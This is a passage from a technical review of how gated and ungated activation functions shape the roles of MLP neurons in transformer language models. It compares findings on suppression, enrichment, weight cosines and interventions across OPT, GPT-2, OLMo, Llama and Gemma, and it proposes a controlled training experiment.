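| 5% | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| 10% | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| 15% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The gate is open on 10% of tokens, where the neuron clearly strengthens the direction. On the other 90% it slightly weakens the direction, enough to make its average effect a slight weakening. The neuron is therefore an enrichment neuron if classified by its strong responses, but opposed if classified by its average effect.

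The two kinds of analysis disagree in OLMo-1B. In its first layers, the weights suggest that neurons strengthen what they read, in line with the many conditional enrichment neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found there. But when Oh and colleagues included the activations, the 16 neurons with the largest effects in each layer mostly counteracted what they read from the first layer onward, and strengthened it only in the last layer. The median cosines of gated models suggest almost the reverse order, with enrichment early and depletion at the end.

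Part of this contrast may come from comparing 16 neurons with the median of a whole layer. Even so, "enrichment early, depletion late" is a finding about the weights of gated models and may not describe their layers' average effect on the residual stream.

### Frequent activity and opposed weights

In both designs, the most frequently active neurons tend to have input and output weights that point in opposing directions. Gurnee and colleagues plotted how often neurons are active against cos(w_in, w_out) and found this pattern in almost all the most frequently active neurons of GPT-2 and Pythia.

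Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between the same cosine and the share of tokens with a positive gate reading, but do not give its size. The sign convention cannot explain this correlation, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out changes neither quantity. So the relation carries over from GELU to SwiGLU.

However, the relation involves different vectors in the two designs. In GPT-2, w_in both determines when the neuron is active and appears in the cosine. In OLMo-7B, the cosine also involves w_in, but w_gate determines when the gate is open. w_gate and w_in are usually close to orthogonal, so the angle between them can't explain why the relation recurs.

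The pattern may instead have a common purpose. A neuron that is active on nearly every token can shrink the component along a direction by a steady fraction, whatever the text is about, and this requires opposed input and output weights. Enrichment is more useful when the neuron is selective and adds related information only after detecting a concept. This explanation would fit both designs, but it is only a conjecture.

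Depth could also contribute to the GPT-2 result. Frequently active, opposed neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network, and each plot covers a whole model. If early layers had both more opposed weights and higher activity, a correlation could appear even if the two were unrelated within each layer. The example code for OLMo-7B avoids this problem by selecting a single layer. Repeating the calculation for each layer of GPT-2 would show how far the relation transfers.

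The correlation in OLMo-7B also makes the reversal described above more likely to be common. Neurons with positive cosines tend to have gates that are rarely open, and such gates can turn enrichment into slight weakening on average.

### How well weights predict behaviour

Vocabulary projection describes only a minority of neurons well. Oh and colleagues examined every neuron in three GELU models with 405 million parameters. Only one neuron in twelve changed the next-token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two leading candidates, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the network. About seven in ten of all the neurons wrote in a direction opposed to the one they read from, changed the scores by less than that threshold, and passed their contribution to neurons in later layers.

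A contribution also shrinks as it passes through later layers. About three fifths of its expected effect remained after four layers, and about one fifth after twelve. If OPT is similar, the projection of a detector in layer 5 of 64 is weak evidence about the final score of the token the detector seems to suppress.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested how much more researchers can learn from weights by separating the concepts in a weight vector. Their method, ROTATE, searches for a vector close to the original whose vocabulary projection has high kurtosis, meaning that it affects a few tokens much more than the rest. It then hides the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Each resulting vector, called a "vocabulary channel", should represent one concept.

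The researchers applied ROTATE to 100 random neurons in each of four layers of two gated models. A language model described each channel, and another prompt produced 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel counted as faithful if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. To test completeness, a language model was given real texts that strongly activate the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description out of five, so chance accuracy was 20%. For comparison, the researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to break activations into simpler parts.

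| Model and layer | Faithful channels | Faithful, best autoencoder method | Faithful, random baseline | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% |

The weights clearly contain information about behaviour, but 29 to 54% of the channels failed the faithfulness test. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that concepts are harder to separate in early layers. However, layer 18 of Gemma scored almost the same as layer 4, so the difference between the models seems to matter more than depth.

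The test doesn't isolate weights completely, because although ROTATE finds its channels without running text, the descriptions also drew on texts that activate the neuron. Most of the input tests used only w_gate, on the grounds that gate activations are mostly positive. This can be true of strong activations, but in the ten gated models discussed earlier, most gates are closed at any given token.

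Removing a channel from w_gate gave stronger evidence, because the neuron's activation fell close to zero on texts associated with that channel but hardly changed on the neuron's other texts. The researchers also had the model turn w_out into text. Removing a channel from w_out made that channel's tokens 87 to 90% less frequent in this text. This shows that the channels are separate parts of the vector, but not that the neuron affects ordinary predictions in the same way.

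Weights and activations are complementary for describing neurons. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that descriptions based on both a neuron's top activating texts and its vocabulary projection were better than descriptions based on either alone. ROTATE's descriptions explained the strongest activations about as well as these combined descriptions did, and explained moderate activations better. ROTATE also won 63 to 69% of comparisons on moderate activations with a method that uses only activating texts. Top activations therefore explain a neuron's strongest responses well but miss much of what it does the rest of the time.

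### Interventions as the deciding test

When a neuron's weights and activations suggest different roles, researchers can change the neuron and measure the effect on the prediction, provided the intervention matches the claim being tested. For example, removing a neuron can show whether it lowers a token's score, but not whether it detects that token, because a perfect detector may have no effect on the output.

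Weights and activations can help decide which neurons are worth testing. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) measures one neuron's influence on another by multiplying the absolute dot product of their weights by the standard deviation of the first neuron's normalized activation. A neuron with a dot product of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.05. One with a dot product of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.2, although weights alone would rank it lower.

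Weights alone can identify an influential group of neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights connect to five induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model continue repeated text. Fixing the top 1,000 neurons at their average activations removed 19.5% of the model's advantage on repeated text, compared with 0.1% for random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer. But fixing the top 100 removed less than 1%, so a high rank was weak evidence that any one neuron mattered.

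The random groups are essential to this result because removing many neurons can harm a model whatever those neurons do. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses the same kind of control and says it remains unsettled whether individual neurons are the right unit of analysis.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer some of the best evidence that they can be. They looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that is sufficient for a particular behaviour, in the gated Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They estimated each neuron's contribution from gradients, kept the neurons with the largest contributions and fixed all others at their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that survives:

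(preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons)

Faithfulness is 0.95 if the logit for "are" exceeds the logit for "is" by 4 in the full model, by 3.8 in the circuit, and by 0 when every neuron is fixed. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Fixing only those neurons removed nearly all of the logit difference.

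In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, Arora and colleagues grouped 23 neurons into six clusters, using descriptions based on the texts that activate them. They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a constant. This avoids the sign problem because it scales each neuron's output under either sign convention. Scaling five of the six clusters changed the top answer as expected. For example, weakening the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" cluster did not change the top answer, even though its neurons' descriptions fit the task. Other neurons may have compensated, or the cluster may not matter much for this question.

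A neuron's activations and its effects can suggest different descriptions of it. From the texts that activate it, one neuron in layer 23 appears to respond to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. When Arora and colleagues scaled its activation, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions, which shows that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

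Causal results also depend on the text. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines two-step questions in three gated models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Small groups of neurons had almost the same pattern of effects when the researchers rephrased a question, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On questions that required a different chain of facts, the effect of the same neurons, relative to the starting value, fell from 1.5–1.9 to 0.09–0.18. An experiment on a few prompts can therefore establish what a neuron does on those prompts, but calling it a suppressor in general requires interventions across the range of texts on which it is active.

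## Whether the activation function causes the differences

Interventions can establish what a neuron does in one model, but they don't explain why two models have different neurons. From the contrast with OPT and GPT-2, Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models' "internal structure is quite different from older models with GeLU or ReLU". The activation function is the only difference between the models that they mention. As a causal argument, this would run as follows:

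1. OPT and GPT-2 have ungated neurons, while the 12 models in the 2025 comparison have gated ones.
2. Some kinds of neuron sit at different depths in the two groups.
3. Nothing else that differs between the groups could have moved these neurons.
4. Therefore the activation function is responsible.

The models differ in activation function, and the reversal in layer placement is plausible, though the studies behind it measured different sets of neurons. But the models also differ in many other ways, and nobody has ruled those out as causes, so it doesn't follow that the activation function causes the differences in findings.

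### Differences that follow from the formula

A few differences follow directly from the activation function. For instance, gated neurons can have strongly negative activations, which ungated neurons can't. *Through the Looking Glass* reports negative activations for 47% of the components that carry a prediction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 48% in Llama-3.2-1B, both gated models, and for none in GPT-2, which is ungated.

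The same study amplified single components and checked whether the tokens their output weights point towards gained the most. They did in 97% of cases in GPT-2, but in only 57% in Qwen and 52% in Llama, where chance is about 50%. Accounting for the activation's sign raised the rates in the two gated models to 97% and 96%.

The formula does not determine where in the network training will place a kind of neuron. For that, researchers have to compare models.

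### What else differs between the model families

| | OPT | GPT-2 | Pythia | Llama | OLMo-7B | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU | GELU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | GEGLU |
| Token positions | learned vectors | learned vectors | rotary | rotary | rotary | rotary |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Its place | before each block | before | before | before | before | before and after |
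| Biases in the MLP | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dropout | yes | yes | no | none reported | no | none reported |
| Embedding and unembedding | tied | tied | separate | mostly separate | separate | tied |
| Attention and MLP | in sequence | in sequence | in parallel | in sequence | in sequence | in sequence |
| Training text | 180 billion tokens | 40 GB of web pages | 300 billion tokens | 2 to 15 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 2 or 8 trillion tokens |

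Rotary encoding rotates vectors inside attention according to their position and adds nothing to the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the residual stream's numbers before rescaling them, while RMSNorm only rescales. In Pythia, the MLP layer's input does not include the output of attention in the same block, so *Through the Looking Glass* excludes the family. The smaller Llama 3.2 models tie their input and output embeddings.

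Several of these features, including tied embeddings, could plausibly change what neurons do. If a model uses the same vector, say (2, 0), to represent a token and to score it, the residual stream initially gives that token a score of 4 to come next. Since words rarely repeat immediately, the model has to remove this score, and neurons that detect a token and suppress it would do so. With separate embeddings, the unembedding vector could be (0, 2), which makes the starting score 0 and leaves nothing to remove. OPT ties its embeddings and OLMo-7B does not, so if OLMo-7B lacks early detectors that suppress their triggers, the reason could be its separate embeddings instead of its gating. Gemma-2 has both gating and tied embeddings, so searching for these detectors there would help separate the two explanations.

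Biases matter because a detector has to stay inactive on every token except its trigger, and the simplest way to set that threshold is a negative bias. *Through the Looking Glass* tested the effect of a threshold by writing new associations into single neurons of a GELU model without biases. An edit succeeded if the new token reached the top ten after its trigger and did not gain elsewhere, and if loss rose by less than 10%. Success rose from 25% to 75% when the edit included a threshold, built from a direction in which the layer's input barely varies. A model can therefore have effective thresholds without bias terms.

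Training length alone can also determine whether a model has a particular kind of neuron. Voita and colleagues trained a 125M OPT model on a smaller dataset and looked for positional neurons after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. Neurons that switch on and off repeatedly with position in the text were present only after 300,000 batches.

### Models that share some features but not others

OPT-350M uses ReLU like the other OPT models, but it normalizes after each block instead of before. It has positional neurons, but it has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not limited to a few trigger tokens. ReLU alone is therefore not enough to produce dead neurons or sparse triggers, though it may still be necessary.

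OPT-350M matters because the main findings disappear in it, although it has the same activation function as the other OPT models. Voita and colleagues attribute this exception to normalization. The model's unusual token embeddings could also explain it, since its published configuration gives them 512 numbers, which an extra matrix expands to the 1,024 of the residual stream. The place of normalization cannot explain the contrast between the other OPT models and Llama, because both normalize before each block.

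Pythia uses GELU, LayerNorm and biases, like GPT-2, but it also uses rotary positions, separate embeddings and no dropout, like OLMo-7B. Pythia and GPT-2 both show a late shift from prediction to suppression neurons, and in both the most active neurons have opposed weights. If gated models turn out to lack either pattern, the three features Pythia shares with OLMo-7B are unlikely to be the reason.

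The two Gemma-2 models use GEGLU, yet the median cosine between their input and output weights changes across layers in the same way as in the ten SwiGLU models. Gemma-2's gate uses GELU, as GPT-2's neurons do. If the order of enrichment and depletion does differ between Gemma-2 and GPT-2, GELU alone can't be the cause, and gating is more likely to be the part of the activation function that matters. Gemma-2 also has tied embeddings like GPT-2, and OLMo has LayerNorm like GPT-2, so neither feature prevents a model from showing the pattern seen in gated models.

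Two rows of the table, MLP biases and training tokens, still divide the six families exactly as gating does. The three ungated families have MLP biases and were trained on well under a trillion tokens, while the three gated families have no MLP biases and were trained on at least two trillion. Comparing these families therefore can't separate the effect of gating from the effects of those two features. The GELU models used in *Through the Looking Glass* are ungated and have no biases, so computing their cosines layer by layer would at least show whether biases matter.

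OPT-125M and GPT2-small are the best existing pair for testing the smaller change from ReLU to GELU. Each has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and of the properties listed in the table, they differ only in activation function and training text. But no published study appears to have looked for token detectors or depletion neurons in both.

### Matched models with ReLU, GELU and softplus

*Through the Looking Glass* trained GPT-2-sized models with the same data, depth, width and schedule but different activation functions, including GELU, ReLU, sigmoid and softplus (log(1 + e^x), a smoothed version of ReLU). The ReLU, sigmoid and softplus models also pass the values that attention collects through a sigmoid, which the GELU models don't, although the paper describes the activation function as the only difference. Comparing ReLU with softplus therefore changes only the activation function, while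 comparing ReLU with GELU also changes the attention mechanism.

The table shows two measurements on these models and on two models trained by other people. To measure cancellation, the study counted how many components make up 90% of a prediction's score, first adding the sizes of all contributions and then letting positive and negative ones cancel. The cancellation ratio is the first count divided by the second. A neuron is token-selective if its response is more concentrated on a few tokens than those of 95% of random directions in the same layer.

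| | GELU, matched | Softplus, matched | ReLU, matched | GPT-2 (GELU) | OPT-125M (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation ratio | 452 | 456 | 98 | 264 | 106 |
| Token-selective neurons | 38% | 70% | 64% | 22% | 11% |

Cancellation is lowest with ReLU in the matched models, and OPT, which uses ReLU, has the lowest ratio of the 12 outside models, so ReLU probably reduces cancellation. The evidence on token selectivity conflicts. Neurons are less selective in OPT than in GPT-2, but the matched ReLU model has far more selective neurons than the matched GELU model. The altered attention may account for part of the gap between the matched models, since the softplus and sigmoid models also score high on selectivity.

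Comparing public models can also hide an effect of the activation function. In the matched models, the number of earlier components that each component draws on differs clearly by activation function. There is no clear difference among the public models, where the ranges for OPT, GPT-2, Llama and Gemma overlap.

Among the matched models, the share of token-selective neurons declines with depth in the GELU model but holds steady through most of the network in the models with other activation functions. A design change can therefore alter how a kind of neuron is distributed across layers even when data and size are fixed, but here too the cause could be the change to attention rather than the activation function.

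The matched ReLU neurons respond to only 2.4 to 2.7 tokens each, compared with 5.3 to 6.7 in the sigmoid models with the same attention. This supports the idea that ReLU makes narrow detectors like OPT's more likely. The evidence that ReLU also leads to dead neurons like OPT's is weaker. In three ReLU models, 0.9%, 4.7% and 10.2% of neurons respond to nothing, but these figures overlap with the sigmoid models' range of 0.2% to 4.1%.

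Differences in model quality complicate all of these comparisons. The ReLU models had about 10% higher perplexity than the others, and worse training can itself make neurons look clearer. Among eight GELU models that differed only in seed, the weights agreed better with the tokens that activate each neuron in the three that trained badly (41 to 49%) than in the five that trained well (34 to 38%).

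Some of the apparent effect of GELU may come from the measurement. GELU's output falls as its input rises towards −0.75, so among tokens in that range, a higher pre-activation gives a lower activation. About 60% of the pre-activations in the trained GELU models are in that range. *Through the Looking Glass* compared, in one trained model, each neuron's eight strongest tokens by average pre-activation with its eight strongest by average activation. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 67%. Replacing GELU with softplus in this calculation, without retraining, raised it to 96%. So two models could have equally orderly weights but differ in how well those weights predict recorded activations.

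### Softmax linear units

The best-known attempt to change neurons through the activation function dates from 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all pre-activations in a layer, and softmax turns it into positive weights that add up to one. Large values suppress small ones. Pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The function therefore shrinks features spread across many neurons more than features that occupy a single neuron.

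By itself, SoLU made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller, but an extra LayerNorm after it removed this penalty. Elhage and colleagues then trained matched pairs of SoLU and GELU models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At five sizes, they drew 60 neurons from each model, 600 in total. A rater who did not know which model a neuron came from spent one or two minutes on texts that strongly activated it. The rater called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

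For models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35% of GELU neurons. With 240 neurons of each type, that gap is more than five standard errors. At 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the other two models. This estimate is rough because it is based on 60 neurons, but it suggests that a good part of the gain came from normalization. Without this control, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the activation function.

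Elhage and colleagues also warned that SoLU may hide features instead of making them clearer. When a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks it, but the LayerNorm that follows can enlarge it again. In an unblinded check, one of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

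The experiment showed that researchers can train models at scale that differ only in activation function and compare their neurons blindly. It did not measure suppression, count neurons by kind and layer, or include any gated models.

### Gating in one-layer models

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) compared gated and ungated layers directly, though in tiny one-layer transformers. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks often solve this with waves of different frequencies, and in ungated models a single neuron tends to follow one frequency. They measured the share of each neuron's variation that belongs to its strongest frequency, which is 1 for a neuron that follows a single wave.

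Across five seeds, with nearly equal parameter counts, the average was 0.34 for ungated neurons and 0.17 for gated ones, although both kinds of model solved the task almost perfectly. The waves were still present in combinations of gated neurons. Whether the gate used Swish or GELU made no material difference, which again suggests that the multiplication matters more than the exact function.

The result is suggestive at best. The averages had standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12 across seeds, so the gap is only about two standard errors. Also, only the ungated layers had biases, which is the same confound as in the large models.

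Individual neurons can be useful for interpreting gated language models. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, and tests on Gemma 2 supported this. The study did not include an ungated model, so gating could still spread features over more neurons than an ungated design would.

### Bilinear layers and conversion to ReLU

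A bilinear layer keeps the multiplication of a gated layer but has no nonlinear function. Each neuron writes

(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes the performance of bilinear layers as similar to that of SwiGLU. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes, however, that they lag behind in some settings, and proposes a new gate function to close the gap.

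Bilinear layers attract interpretability researchers because each output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any output direction, a matrix describes all these products, and its eigenvectors give the input directions that matter most, without running the model on text. But an eigenvector usually combines many neurons, so this method analyzes eigenvectors instead of individual neurons.

Bilinear layers also clarify what the nonlinear function contributes to the layer pattern in gated models. Reversing any two of a bilinear neuron's three vectors leaves its output unchanged. If those two are w_gate and w_out, cos(w_in, w_out) changes sign, so the same neuron can count as enrichment or as depletion. As with the skew of gated neurons, training should produce both versions equally often, so the median cosine should be near zero in every layer. Swish and GELU break this symmetry, because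 reversing the gate reading doesn't simply reverse their output. The pattern of positive medians early and negative medians late therefore requires a nonlinear gate as well as multiplication. (A bilinear layer could still weaken what it reads, but this cosine would not reveal it.)

Researchers can also change the activation function of a model that is already trained. For example, further training phased out the negative gate values of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which made its gate more like ReLU. Measuring the cosines before and after such a conversion would take little compute. If the layer pattern changed, the function would be a likely cause, provided that a copy given ordinary further training did not change too. An unchanged pattern would be weaker evidence that the function doesn't matter, because the model might have kept the arrangement it learned with Swish. The converted model is also still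 gated, so this comparison can't test the effect of gating.

### A controlled test

Researchers have already trained matched models with different activation functions at a much larger scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters, with equal parameter counts and computation, and finds a gap in training loss that grows to 1%. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) swaps GELU, ReLU and Swish within a modified gated layer and keeps everything else fixed. Both papers report performance but not what kinds of neurons the models contain.

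A decisive experiment could compare models trained with ReLU, GELU and GEGLU, the activation functions used in OPT, GPT-2 and Gemma. Going from ReLU to GELU changes only the shape of the function, and going from GELU to GEGLU adds only the gate. All the models would have the same position encoding, normalization, embeddings and attention, and would train on the same text in the same order. With a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, an ungated layer of 4,096 neurons has as many weights as a gated layer of 2,731, so the results should be reported as shares of neurons rather than counts.

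Each trained model should count as one data point, since the thousands of neurons from one run are not independent evidence. With five models per activation function, there is a 2 in 252 (0.8%) chance that all five with one function would score higher than all five with the other even if the function made no difference. With three models each, the chance is 2 in 20 (10%). Because three of the eight GELU runs described above failed, it would be prudent to start eight runs per function to end up with five. Training a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 17 hours on one H100 GPU, assuming 40% of the chip's peak speed, so 24 runs would take roughly 400 GPU-hours.

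Each model would then go through the same measurements, one for each meaning of suppression:

- Find token detectors with the 95% criteria and a common rule for the activation cutoff, then remove them and record whether their triggers' scores rise.
- Select the neurons whose output weights affect few tokens, and use recorded activations to determine how much each promotes and suppresses.
- Measure how much each neuron strengthens or weakens its reading along w_in on real text.

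Researchers should compare the models both after equal training and at equal loss, to keep differences in quality from passing as effects of the function. Suppose they summarize each kind of neuron by its average relative depth, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. The possible results for neurons that weaken what they read would include these:

| ReLU | GELU | GEGLU | Most likely cause of the reversal between published models |
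|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Gating |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | The smooth function, though GPT-2 would then be an exception |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Something in OPT and GPT-2 that the experiment left out, such as biases |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Something in the later models that the experiment left out, such as longer training |

Training a second set of GELU models with biases would test the explanation in the third row, and continuing one training run per activation function until it reaches ten times as many tokens would test the explanation in the fourth.
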